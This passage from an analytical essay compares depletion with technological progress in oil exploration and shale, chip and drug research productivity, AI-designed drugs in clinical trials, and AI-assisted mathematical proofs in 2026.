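Other studies disagree about oil too. Managi and colleagues cite Marie Fagan's 1997 study of 27 large American producers. It estimated that depletion alone would have raised finding costs by 12 percent a year between 1977 and 1994, and that technology overtook depletion only after 1989. *The tug-of-war between resource depletion and technological change*, a Norwegian paper on eight regions of the world from 1981 to 2009, finds that depletion and technology both significantly affected the cost of finding oil in every region. *Exploration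 and Development of U.S. Oil and Gas Fields, 1955-2002*, however, concludes that growing scarcity dominated the pattern of American drilling. The Gulf may have been an unusually favourable case, with a large area of deep water next to an established industry.

Much of the improvement in oil companies' tools came from outside the oil industry. Cuddington and Moss list 32 computer technologies, 24 of which came into use after 1970, and the remotely operated vehicles that work on deepwater equipment came from the marine industry. Surveys got better largely because computers did, and computers would have improved whether or not anyone found oil in the Gulf. The Gulf is evidence that better tools can more than offset depletion for a long time, but not that a search can speed itself up by improving its own tools.

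### Shale: new oil from known rock

Oil forms in fine-grained rock such as shale. Some of it moves into more open rock, such as sandstone, and collects there in the reservoirs that drillers traditionally look for. Much of it stays behind, in pores so small and poorly connected that it hardly flows. A vertical well through such rock produces very little, because it touches only a short stretch of the layer and oil from farther away can't reach it.

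Horizontal drilling deals with the first of these difficulties. The crew drills down to the layer, then gradually turns the drill sideways and continues, sometimes for several kilometres. Rock layers are usually much wider than they are thick, so this exposes far more oil-bearing rock, as Agri-Pulse's *Horizontally drilled oil wells are among the best producers* (2016) explains. Modern horizontal drilling was already commercially successful in the 1980s.

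In hydraulic fracturing, a crew pumps water, sand and chemicals into the well at high pressure, which cracks the rock. When the pressure drops, the sand holds the cracks open and oil flows through them into the well.

Neither technique depends on finding a new oil province. The most productive shale region is the Permian Basin of western Texas and southeastern New Mexico, where companies had been drilling since the 1920s, often straight through the tight layers to reach better reservoirs. Geologists knew that the tight rock held oil, but a company that tested it in 1960 would have produced little. The same rock is now one of the largest sources of oil in the world.

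In the previous section's invented basin, shale would be an extra layer, counted as zero in the original list of fields. Better search instruments could not have added it, because people already knew it was there. A search can therefore recover when people learn to use something they had already found and rejected. A forecast based only on the remaining finds of the old kind will miss this kind of recovery.

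### American output after 2008

US oil production peaked at about 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970, then declined for 38 years, to about 5 million a day in 2008, according to annual totals in Deming's *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (2023). Production passed its 1970 peak in 2018. In 2025 it averaged 13.6 million barrels a day, the most any country has ever produced in a year, according to EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026).

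Hubbert's bell-shaped curves showed US oil production falling towards zero by 2019. The country produced 4.5 billion barrels that year, which Deming puts at more than six times the figure on Hubbert's higher curve and more than thirteen times the figure on the lower one. By the end of 2021 it had produced 239 billion barrels in total, well above Hubbert's higher estimate of 200 billion for all time.

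US oil production had already exceeded Hubbert's forecast before the shale boom. In 2000 it was 2.3 times the level on his declining curve, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*. But on a chart of the lower 48 states, which excludes Alaska, the forecast still looked fairly good in about 2010, according to Conversable Economist's *The Remarkable Renaissance in US Fossil Fuel Production* (2019).

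Deming blames the error partly on Hubbert's political beliefs, but his better criticism concerns two examples in Hubbert's own paper. Ohio's oil production had peaked in the 1890s and then declined slowly, much like a bell curve. Illinois's had peaked twice. The second peak came after companies began exploring with seismic surveys in 1937, and it was about four times as high as the first. Hubbert knew that new technology had caused it, and he had written years earlier that production might have several peaks, but he still drew a single peak for the country. Ohio later stopped fitting the pattern too, and in 2019 it produced more oil than it had in the 1890s.

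Conventional oil production kept declining during the shale boom as older fields ran down. In December 2024 horizontal wells supplied 94 percent of the oil from the lower 48 states, according to EIA's *Rapid declines from horizontal wells require more drilling to sustain production* (2025). Total production there was 11.2 million barrels a day, so vertical wells supplied only about 0.7 million. That figure is an imperfect measure of conventional oil, because companies also drill horizontally into conventional reservoirs, and some stopped drilling vertical wells because shale was more profitable. Still, it suggests that Hubbert was wrong mainly about what would count as recoverable oil.

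### Does technology create resources?

Some economists had long argued that it was a mistake to assume, as Hubbert did, a fixed total of recoverable oil. According to Deming, Erich Zimmermann wrote in 1933 that whether something is a resource depends on what people want and what they can do with it. On this view, oil that costs too much to extract is not a resource. Julian Simon later argued that raw materials and energy were becoming less scarce because people kept finding better ways to obtain and use them.

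Adelman (1990), in *Mineral Depletion, with Special Reference to Petroleum*, argued that there is no fixed stock of oil, only a flow into reserves, the oil that companies have located and can extract at a profit. Companies add to reserves until the next barrel costs too much, leaving an unknown amount in the ground. On this view, cost is the useful sign of scarcity. Adelman found that the cost of developing oil fields worldwide had been stable since 1955 and concluded that oil had not become scarcer. Discoveries had by then fallen far below their 1960s peak, so a geologist who counted barrels found and an economist who looked at costs could reach opposite conclusions about the same years.

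A working version of the paper goes further and calls mineral resources "inexhaustible". Taken literally, this is false, since the Earth contains a finite amount of oil. But Adelman also makes a much more careful claim there, that scarcity is the uncertain result of a tug-of-war between diminishing returns and growing knowledge.

At a United Nations conference in 1949, the geologist A. I. Levorsen remarked that an undiscovered oil pool exists only as an idea in a geologist's mind. Hubbert objected that our opinions have no influence on how much petroleum there is. He was right about the oil in the ground, but his forecast needed the amount that people can recover, which does depend on their ideas.

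Oil production depends on price as well as knowledge. In January, EIA (2026) forecast that American production would slip to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027. The forecast assumed an oil price of about $50 a barrel that year, according to OK Energy Today's *Less drilling but continued high production of oil in 2025 forecast* (2026). By July, EIA expected an average price of $88 in 2026 and had raised its forecast for 2027 to 14.2 million barrels a day. EIA also expected wells to become more productive, but the main change over those six months was in the price of oil.

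A change of definition can raise the reported output of tight oil, which is oil from rock that it hardly flows through, without producing any more fuel. In March, EIA (2026) revised its list of the Permian rock formations that it counts as sources of tight oil. The revision added 0.2 million barrels a day to its tight oil figure by reclassifying the output of existing wells. Shale was a real gain because companies could sell oil that they previously could not get out of the rock. Anyone who claims that a search has escaped depletion by widening what counts as a find should be able to show a gain of that kind.

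### Fast decline and the best acreage

A shale well's output starts high and falls quickly. Wells in the lower 48 states produced 11.0 million barrels a day in December 2023. A year later the same wells produced 6.7 million, 39 percent less. Companies brought more than 15,000 new wells into production during 2024. These added 4.4 million barrels a day, nearly all of which replaced the output the older wells had lost.

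In 2013, declines in older wells offset only 69 percent of the new oil in six major shale regions (Sieminski, 2013, *EIA Drilling Productivity Report*). The two figures cover different areas, and the share must approach 100 percent whenever total production stops growing, whatever the reason. The increase therefore doesn't prove that new wells have become worse, but it does show how much drilling the industry now needs to keep production level.

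New wells have kept producing more. In the Permian, combined oil and gas output rose from 2.9 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2015 to 11.2 million in 2025, while the number of new wells each year stayed fairly stable, according to EIA's *Longer wells boost Permian crude oil and natural gas production* (2026). Across the lower 48 states, companies drilled 1 percent fewer wells in 2025 than in 2024, but production still grew slightly.

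Output per well overstates the improvement, however, because the wells have become longer. The average horizontal section of a new Permian well grew from 6,149 feet in 2015 to 10,867 feet in 2025, an increase of 77 percent, so some of the extra oil per well comes from extra drilling. The near-fourfold rise in regional output also overstates the improvement in each new well, because it includes oil from wells drilled in earlier years. Companies save money by drilling one long well instead of two short ones, but they also work through the rock faster. They now drill about 6,000 new wells a year in the Permian, with horizontal sections totalling nearly 20,000 kilometres.

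Shale rock varies in quality, and companies have every reason to drill the best first, so shale, like any other find, has its own depletion curve. The older shale regions may be some way along theirs. In 2025 production fell slightly in the Bakken region of North Dakota and Montana and rose by only 1.6 percent in the Eagle Ford in Texas, while the Permian supplied most of the national growth. Lower oil prices could also explain the weak results, since they discouraged drilling everywhere.

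Even the Permian may be showing signs of ageing. Its gas production grew by 60 percent between 2021 and 2025, while its oil production grew by 39 percent, according to EIA's *Permian natural gas production increased faster than crude oil* (2026). Reservoirs often produce a larger share of gas as their pressure falls, although companies may also have moved into areas that held more gas from the start.

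Shale profits are too thin for drillers to move to much worse rock unless prices rise or methods improve. Oil executives estimated that a new well in 2025 needed $61 a barrel to break even in one of the Permian's two largest basins and $62 in the other. Oil sold for an average of $65 that year. Economics from the Top Down's *US Oil-and-Gas Production* (2026) collects press warnings from 2025 that the boom was ending, and considers the worries about shale's profitability justified. Record output in 2025 doesn't refute those worries, since Hubbert's critics could also point to record output in 1970, just before a 38-year decline.

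## Computer chips and medicines: research effort against results

Hall and Cleveland judged American oil exploration by dividing what companies found by the feet they drilled. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, applied the same kind of calculation to research. They chose fields with measurable progress, such as computer chips and crops, and found that research productivity had fallen in almost all of them.

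### How to measure research effort

Research effort has no standard unit like the feet drilled in oil exploration. Counting researchers ignores differences in ability and leaves out equipment. Spending is misleading too, because the same sum buys less research as salaries rise. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided research spending by the average income of American men with a university degree. A laboratory that spends $10 million when graduates earn $10,000 has 1,000 "effective researchers". If it later spends $50 million when graduates earn $50,000, it still has 1,000. Less able researchers earn less, so hiring them adds less to the total.

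The economists measured progress as a percentage growth rate. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a field growing at the same rate forever. Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, and the economists set out to test this.

### Moore's law as a research record

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a processor chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35 percent a year if compounded continuously. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in an earlier version of the paper, treated this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They measured research effort by converting the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment into effective researchers, and found that it rose 18-fold. Since 18 times as many effective researchers produced the same growth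 rate, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18. The average decline was 6.8 percent a year, which halves productivity about every ten years.

Chips still improved exponentially. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the transistor count by about three million. The industry kept up this pace by putting more and more people and money into research.

The growth equation gives a rough idea of how chips would have improved if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. Bloom and colleagues estimate β, the term for depletion, at 0.2 for chips, so each doubling of the transistor count raised the number of researchers needed to keep up the pace by about 15 percent. With constant effort, each doubling would have taken about 15 percent longer than the one before. By 2014 the transistor count would have doubled about ten times, a roughly thousandfold increase, instead of more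 than 21 times.

A β of 0.2 is low compared with the estimate for the American economy as a whole, which is 3.4. At 3.4, each doubling of productivity raised the research effort needed for steady growth more than tenfold. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to justify paying for the extra research.

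If researchers don't duplicate one another's work, a β of 0.2 gives a returns parameter (r) of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. (The figure depends on the unit. Halving the width of a transistor lets four fit in the space of one, so if we measure progress by width, there are half as many doublings and r is about 2.5.) Moore's law is the usual example of ideas getting harder to find. Yet progress would have accelerated if each doubling of the transistor count had also doubled the number of researchers. That didn't happen, because people did the research and companies paid them out of sales. Thorstad is right that chip makers had to raise their research effort steeply, but it doubled only about four times while the transistor count doubled more than 21 times.

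The 18-fold fall in productivity depends on measuring progress in percentages. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling in 1971. Research effort had grown 18-fold, so each researcher was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors as in 1971. Geologists measure oil yield by counting barrels, and counting transistors in the same way shows no depletion in chip research.

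Bloom and colleagues accept that their definition of an idea is a convenient choice, and that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They defend the definition by noting that living standards also grow by percentages, and that patent statistics for most of the twentieth century fit the view that each new idea brings a proportional improvement. Percentages are also the right measure for recursive self-improvement, where the question is whether each doubling comes sooner than the last.

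The estimate also depends on how research effort is measured. When the economists weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, research productivity fell only 8-fold. When they counted only Intel and AMD, it fell 352-fold. But Intel accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so the growth in its spending since then greatly overstates the industry's.

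Dividing by graduates' incomes may also overstate the growth in research effort. As more people go to university, the average graduate may become less able, so graduates' incomes rise more slowly than the cost of a researcher of fixed ability. When Bloom and colleagues assumed that this cost had risen 1 percentage point a year faster than graduates' incomes, chip research productivity still fell by 5.8 percent a year. Duplicated work matters more. If it made useful effort grow only half as fast as the figures suggest, productivity would have fallen about fourfold instead of 18-fold, though Bloom and colleagues consider this an extreme assumption.

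### Crops, disease and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues found similar declines elsewhere, though their size varied a great deal.

| Measure of progress | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Wheat yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton yields (seed research and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
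| Years of life saved from cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | up 14-fold | down 5-fold |
| Years of life saved from heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

Cotton is the exception, and only when the research total includes work on pesticides and other crop protection. For cancer, each published clinical trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. The yield per trial had risen, however, between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Bloom and colleagues conclude that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

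In the economists' figures for the whole economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. New fields of research, unlike untouched basins in oil exploration, therefore did not make up for the decline in old ones. If new fields had opened fast enough, overall productivity would have held steady even while it fell in every existing field.

Bloom and colleagues attribute the whole decline in growth per research dollar to ideas getting harder to find. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts that decline, but points out that many combinations of causes would fit the same data. It compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel without accelerating any faster, perhaps because the engine is getting less efficient, but perhaps also because the car is going uphill. The objection applies mainly to the economy-wide figures.

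In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used patents as a measure of ideas and tried to separate how much research American firms needed to produce ideas from how much growth followed from them. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm that increased its research spending by 10 percent typically obtained about 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, but from the early 2000s other influences on growth became less favourable.

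*The Rising Returns to R&D*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that research became more effective in American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. It also finds that rivalry between firms increased sharply, and concludes that their research must have become obsolete faster. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* (2025), which draws on an earlier version of that paper, attributes the slowdown to markets. If plant breeders developed better seeds that farmers never bought, for example, crop yields would understate the breeders' progress. According to the article, less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones, so good ideas now do less for the economy.

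Patents are an imperfect measure, because many ideas never become patents and some patents matter far more than others. Fort and colleagues therefore also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Breakthrough patents surged around the personal computer and internet boom, then fell, and had begun to recover when the data ended. Fort and colleagues accept that applied research within one technology has diminishing returns, while basic research can open new fields.

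A steady supply of patents is also compatible with a falling growth rate. If a company holds 1,000 patents and obtains 100 a year, its stock grows by 10 percent in the first year. Ten years later it holds 2,000, and another 100 add only 5 percent. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents per dollar need not mean faster growth in the stock of patents. Both sides can therefore be right, since patents per dollar can hold steady or rise even if constant percentage growth takes more and more effort.

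The criticisms about markets also do little to explain the chip figures, since a transistor count measures a technical achievement whatever the chips sell for. These criticisms matter more for crop yields and for the whole economy, where part of the decline may have nothing to do with research. Even Van Reenen (2017), one of the original economists, wrote in a research brief also called *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that new concepts are "definitely not depleted".

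### Eroom's law

Drug researchers' tools improved enormously, yet each new drug cost more and more to find. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues compared drug companies' research spending since 1950 with the new medicines that the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had approved. After adjusting for inflation, they found that a billion dollars bought half as many new drugs about every nine years. They called this trend Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards.

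Halving every nine years for six decades gives a fall of about a hundredfold. Scannell reports the same figure in a later essay for the OECD. Over the same period, the tools of drug research gained efficiency at rates similar to Moore's law, and DNA sequencing improved even faster. Chemists also learned to make large families of related molecules at once. The 2012 paper estimates that this let each chemist produce perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year.

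A halving every nine years is a decline of about 7 percent a year, close to the 6.8 percent for chips, but the drug figure uses a count of new medicines, while the chip figure uses a percentage growth rate. For decades, drug companies spent more and more on research, and the number of new drugs approved each year hardly changed. Chip makers also spent more and more, but the number of transistors they added kept doubling. By a simple count of results, drug research behaved much more like oil exploration than chip research did.

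### Why new drugs became so expensive

The simplest explanation is depletion, meaning that researchers found the easy medicines first. This is hard to test, because nobody knows how many useful medicines remain. Some evidence suggests that chemists can find new uses for old discoveries. Fort and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teng, which found that researchers were discovering fewer new functional groups (the parts of a molecule that give it its chemical behaviour), but new drugs combining known groups made up for this. Depletion would also have had to be remarkably fast to cancel out such large improvements in tools.

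Scannell and colleagues gave more weight to competition from existing drugs. Unlike an oil field, which eventually runs dry, an old medicine keeps working and usually becomes cheaper when its patent expires. A new drug has to improve on it, and a small improvement is expensive to prove. Suppose 20 percent of untreated patients have a heart attack during a trial, an old drug cuts this to 10 percent, and a new one would cut it to 8 percent. A trial of the new drug against a placebo needs about 250 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. A trial against the old drug needs about 6,400, roughly 25 times as many, even though the new drug is equally effective in both.

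Stricter regulation also raised costs. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the United States began requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. But the number of drugs per billion dollars was already falling before the law and kept falling for decades afterwards. A single rule change can't explain that steady decline, although standards that kept rising could explain part of it. Some of the apparent fall in productivity also reflects better evidence, since companies could previously sell drugs without proving that they worked.

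The best explanation for the failure of better tools concerns laboratory models, the cells and animals researchers use in place of patients. According to the National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp*, perhaps the main bottleneck in drug research is how well these models predict results in people. Scannell and Jim Bosley made this argument in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), using a mathematical model of drug discovery. They found that a fall of 0.1 in the correlation between laboratory results and results in patients could cancel out a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in screening efficiency.

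A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a company scores 10,000 compounds in a laboratory test and chooses the one with the highest score. The scores and the compounds' true benefits in patients each follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them.

- On average, the winning compound's true benefit is about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, where the standard deviation measures how widely the compounds differ.
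- If cheaper screening lets the company test a million compounds, the winner's average benefit rises to about 2.4 standard deviations.
- If the company tests the million compounds on a worse model, with a correlation of 0.4, the average falls back to about 1.9.

A hundred times as much screening then gains nothing. With a poor model, the company mostly gets better at finding compounds that do well in the laboratory.

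Scannell and Bosley suggest that the stock of good laboratory models of disease may run down. When a model predicts well, researchers use it to find effective drugs and then have less reason to keep working on that disease, so they move on to diseases with worse models. Faster screening does little to overcome this kind of depletion. The hypothesis would explain why drugs became more likely to fail in trials than in the 1970s, despite far better laboratory tools. However, nobody has measured the quality of laboratory models consistently since 1950, so the evidence for a long decline is indirect.

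These explanations can all be partly true. Competition and regulation make trials larger and more expensive, and too many weak drugs enter trials because the models used to select them are poor. Cheap screening and sequencing do little to solve either problem. Better screening tools would help much more if they also improved predictions of which drugs will work.

### A recovery after 2010

Eroom's law had probably stopped holding by the time Scannell and colleagues named it. Using their wage-adjusted measure of effort, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for new drugs fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then more than doubled by 2014, to a fifth of its 1970 level. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported that the long decline in drugs per billion dollars had reversed.

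A higher count of drugs can overstate the recovery, because a medicine for a rare disease counts as much as one that helps millions. Companies often need fewer patients to test drugs for rare diseases, and there may be no existing treatment to beat. Turning to these diseases is a little like moving from an old oil basin into deep water, where earlier drillers have taken less. In drug development, as in Gulf of Mexico oil, several decades of decline did not predict what happened in the next decade.

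### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI can help researchers choose a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, or design a molecule that acts on it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the industry has no agreed definition of "AI-discovered", so a drug may be given that label for either use. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) argue that AI is not yet driving drug development.

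Phase 1 trials mainly test safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, and about 70 percent of all drugs move on to phase 2. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI-designed drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, but that the advantage may not last. In an earlier count from a small sample, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI drugs passed phase 1 but only about 40 percent passed phase 2. Some AI-identified drugs have also failed early, including one from Verge Genomics for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, which did not get beyond an early-stage trial.

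If AI improved only the phase 1 pass rate, raising it from 70 percent to as high as 100 percent, companies would get at most 43 percent more approved drugs from the same number of candidates. Most failures happen later. In phase 2, where researchers test a drug on up to several hundred patients for signs that it works, only about 33 percent of drugs move on. Doubling that rate would double the number of approvals if nothing else changed.

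The phase 2 results so far are mixed. In 2025 Insilico Medicine and its collaborators published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by an average of 20 in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients, split into four groups, and its main purpose was to test safety. In the same year, Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

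A few results like these can't establish whether AI has raised the phase 2 pass rate. Researchers would need results for about 60 drugs to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 50 percent from the usual 33 percent. Those results will take time to accumulate, because a phase 2 trial can last up to two years and a phase 3 trial from one to four, and designing a molecule faster doesn't shorten the time patients take to respond.

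Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has got furthest. Its owner, Takeda, reported success in two phase 3 trials in December 2025, and the FDA is due to decide on it in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-designed is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. The drug blocks a protein called TYK2, as does another psoriasis drug that the FDA approved in 2022. Its success is therefore good evidence that computers can help design a molecule, but weak evidence that AI can predict which targets matter in patients. Rentosertib is a better test of that, because Insilico used AI to choose the target as well as to design the molecule, but it has not yet been shown to work in a large trial.

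## Mathematics in 2026: what happened when AI searched an old field

Drug researchers have to wait for patients to respond, whatever tools they use, but a mathematical proof needs no experiment. Mathematicians can write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and then they only have to make sure that the Lean version states the problem they meant to solve. Mathematics therefore gives an early look at what AI can find when results are easy to check. People had also searched the field for centuries before AI systems joined in.

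### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The first big announcement was wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten problems from the long list of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that the model had only found solutions that people had already published.

In early 2026 AI systems proved a number of minor conjectures, and in May an OpenAI model disproved a well-known one. Erdős had conjectured that if you draw n dots on a sheet of paper, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. For decades most mathematicians believed that no arrangement could have many more such pairs than a square grid. According to OpenAI, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will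 Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model's proof came from a single plain query to a chatbot. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes it as the first AI proof that the top journal in mathematics would probably have published if people had done it alone.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. Its results included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and an answer to a central question in group theory. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. None of the ten advances solved any of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million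 each in 2000.

AI agents solved a Millennium problem a month later. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize question was whether a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can. OpenAI set AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of them. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof to build on. About 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof some 88 hours after the start, and another model took 17 hours to formalise it in Lean.

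The agents had a great deal of human work to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and his later work with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. They combined an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into a cascade that contains a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, but only with an irregular outside force pushing the fluid. The prize required a smooth force, and AI supplied the step of smoothing it. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used AI models to smooth the force for the Euler equations. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their use of its models. OpenAI denied looking at their work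 but could not rule out that anonymised data from it had helped train its models.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers the day after the announcement. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial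 suggestion late in the argument.

Few people had expected this so soon. Williams reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But AI may not have been necessary, because Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a 900-page draft proof written without it, which other mathematicians are still checking.

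Oil companies tend to find the largest fields first, but AI systems solved minor problems first and the most famous one last. Large oil fields are easier to hit than small ones, whereas famous problems are usually famous because generations of mathematicians failed to solve them. The AI systems also kept improving. OpenAI had begun training the Navier–Stokes model only on 28 August, and it moved the agents to a newer version while they were working. In 2026, the models improved faster than the remaining problems got harder, but we can infer little from this about how long one fixed model would have kept solving problems.

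### Matrix multiplication: from 3 to 9/4

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way, you combine each row of the first with each column of the second. The answer has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so the total is n³, or eight for two-by-two matrices.

According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that eight multiplications were the minimum and discovered that seven are enough. Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The top right entry of the answer is af + bh. Strassen's method instead computes a(f − h) and (a + b)h, which add up to the same thing. This still takes two multiplications, but each product also helps to produce another entry, and five more products of this kind are enough to get all four entries.

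A large matrix can be cut into four blocks, and the same trick works with blocks in place of numbers. Each doubling of n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. After ten doublings, at n = 1,024, Strassen's method takes about 282 million multiplications and the ordinary method takes 1,074 million. In general, Strassen's method takes about n^2.81 multiplications, because 2^2.81 is about 7. Mathematicians call the lowest power that any method can approach the exponent of matrix multiplication. It can't be below 2, since the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

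Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had brought the best known value down to 2.3755 by 1987. Later improvements were "small and … extremely difficult to obtain", the computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024). Josh Alman and five colleagues held the last human record, 2.3713.

| Date | Record set by | Exponent | Increase in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | Ordinary method | 3 | 8 times |
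| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 | 7 times |
| 1987 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 5.19 times |
| 2024 | Alman and colleagues | 2.3713 | 5.17 times |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI | just under 2.258 | 4.78 times |
| 2 October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 4.76 times |

Between 1987 and 2024 the exponent fell by 0.0042. At that pace it would have taken more than a thousand years to reach 2.25.

The improvements had become small because one method was nearing its limits. Most of the later records came from refining the laser method, and in 2015 Le Gall and two colleagues proved that its standard form could never get below 2.3725. Researchers got slightly below that limit by modifying the method, but according to *Matrix Multiplication*, an online entry on the problem, even broad generalisations of it could not get below about 2.308. OpenAI's proof instead used the way polynomial multiplication behaves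 in a theory that Strassen had developed decades earlier. The field therefore still contained an improvement 29 times as large as all those since 1987 combined, and the proof reached it partly with old tools developed by people.

Other mathematicians soon reworked the result. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) lists an independent proof by Rafael Pass and an extension by Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam from the complex numbers to every system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the method within a month. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam also showed that OpenAI's kind of argument could not prove an exponent below 9/4. This resembled the 2015 theorem about the laser method and left open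 whether a different kind of argument could.

On 24 November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can multiply n×n matrices with an exponent below 9/4. Earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², had shown only that the work must be at least some fixed multiple of n², which still allowed an exponent of 2. The new proof assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin. Such an algorithm would make it possible to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Repeated compression would eventually make these networks smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem, so no such algorithm exists. For any n of 2 or more, multiplying the matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

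An oil company can't prove that a basin is empty, but the search for a lower exponent is over, and no AI system, however capable, will reach 2.24. The record of past gains didn't show how much improvement remained. After nearly forty years of tiny gains, the field looked exhausted when a large improvement was still possible. The biggest gain since the 1980s then came within days of the last one possible. At that point, researchers who expected an exponent of 2 would have thought that two-thirds of the distance remained.

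This result doesn't speed up AI training, even though training involves an enormous amount of matrix multiplication, because the exponent describes how the work grows for extremely large matrices. Maier expects no change in practical computing.

### Elliptic curves: a bigger search with an old technique

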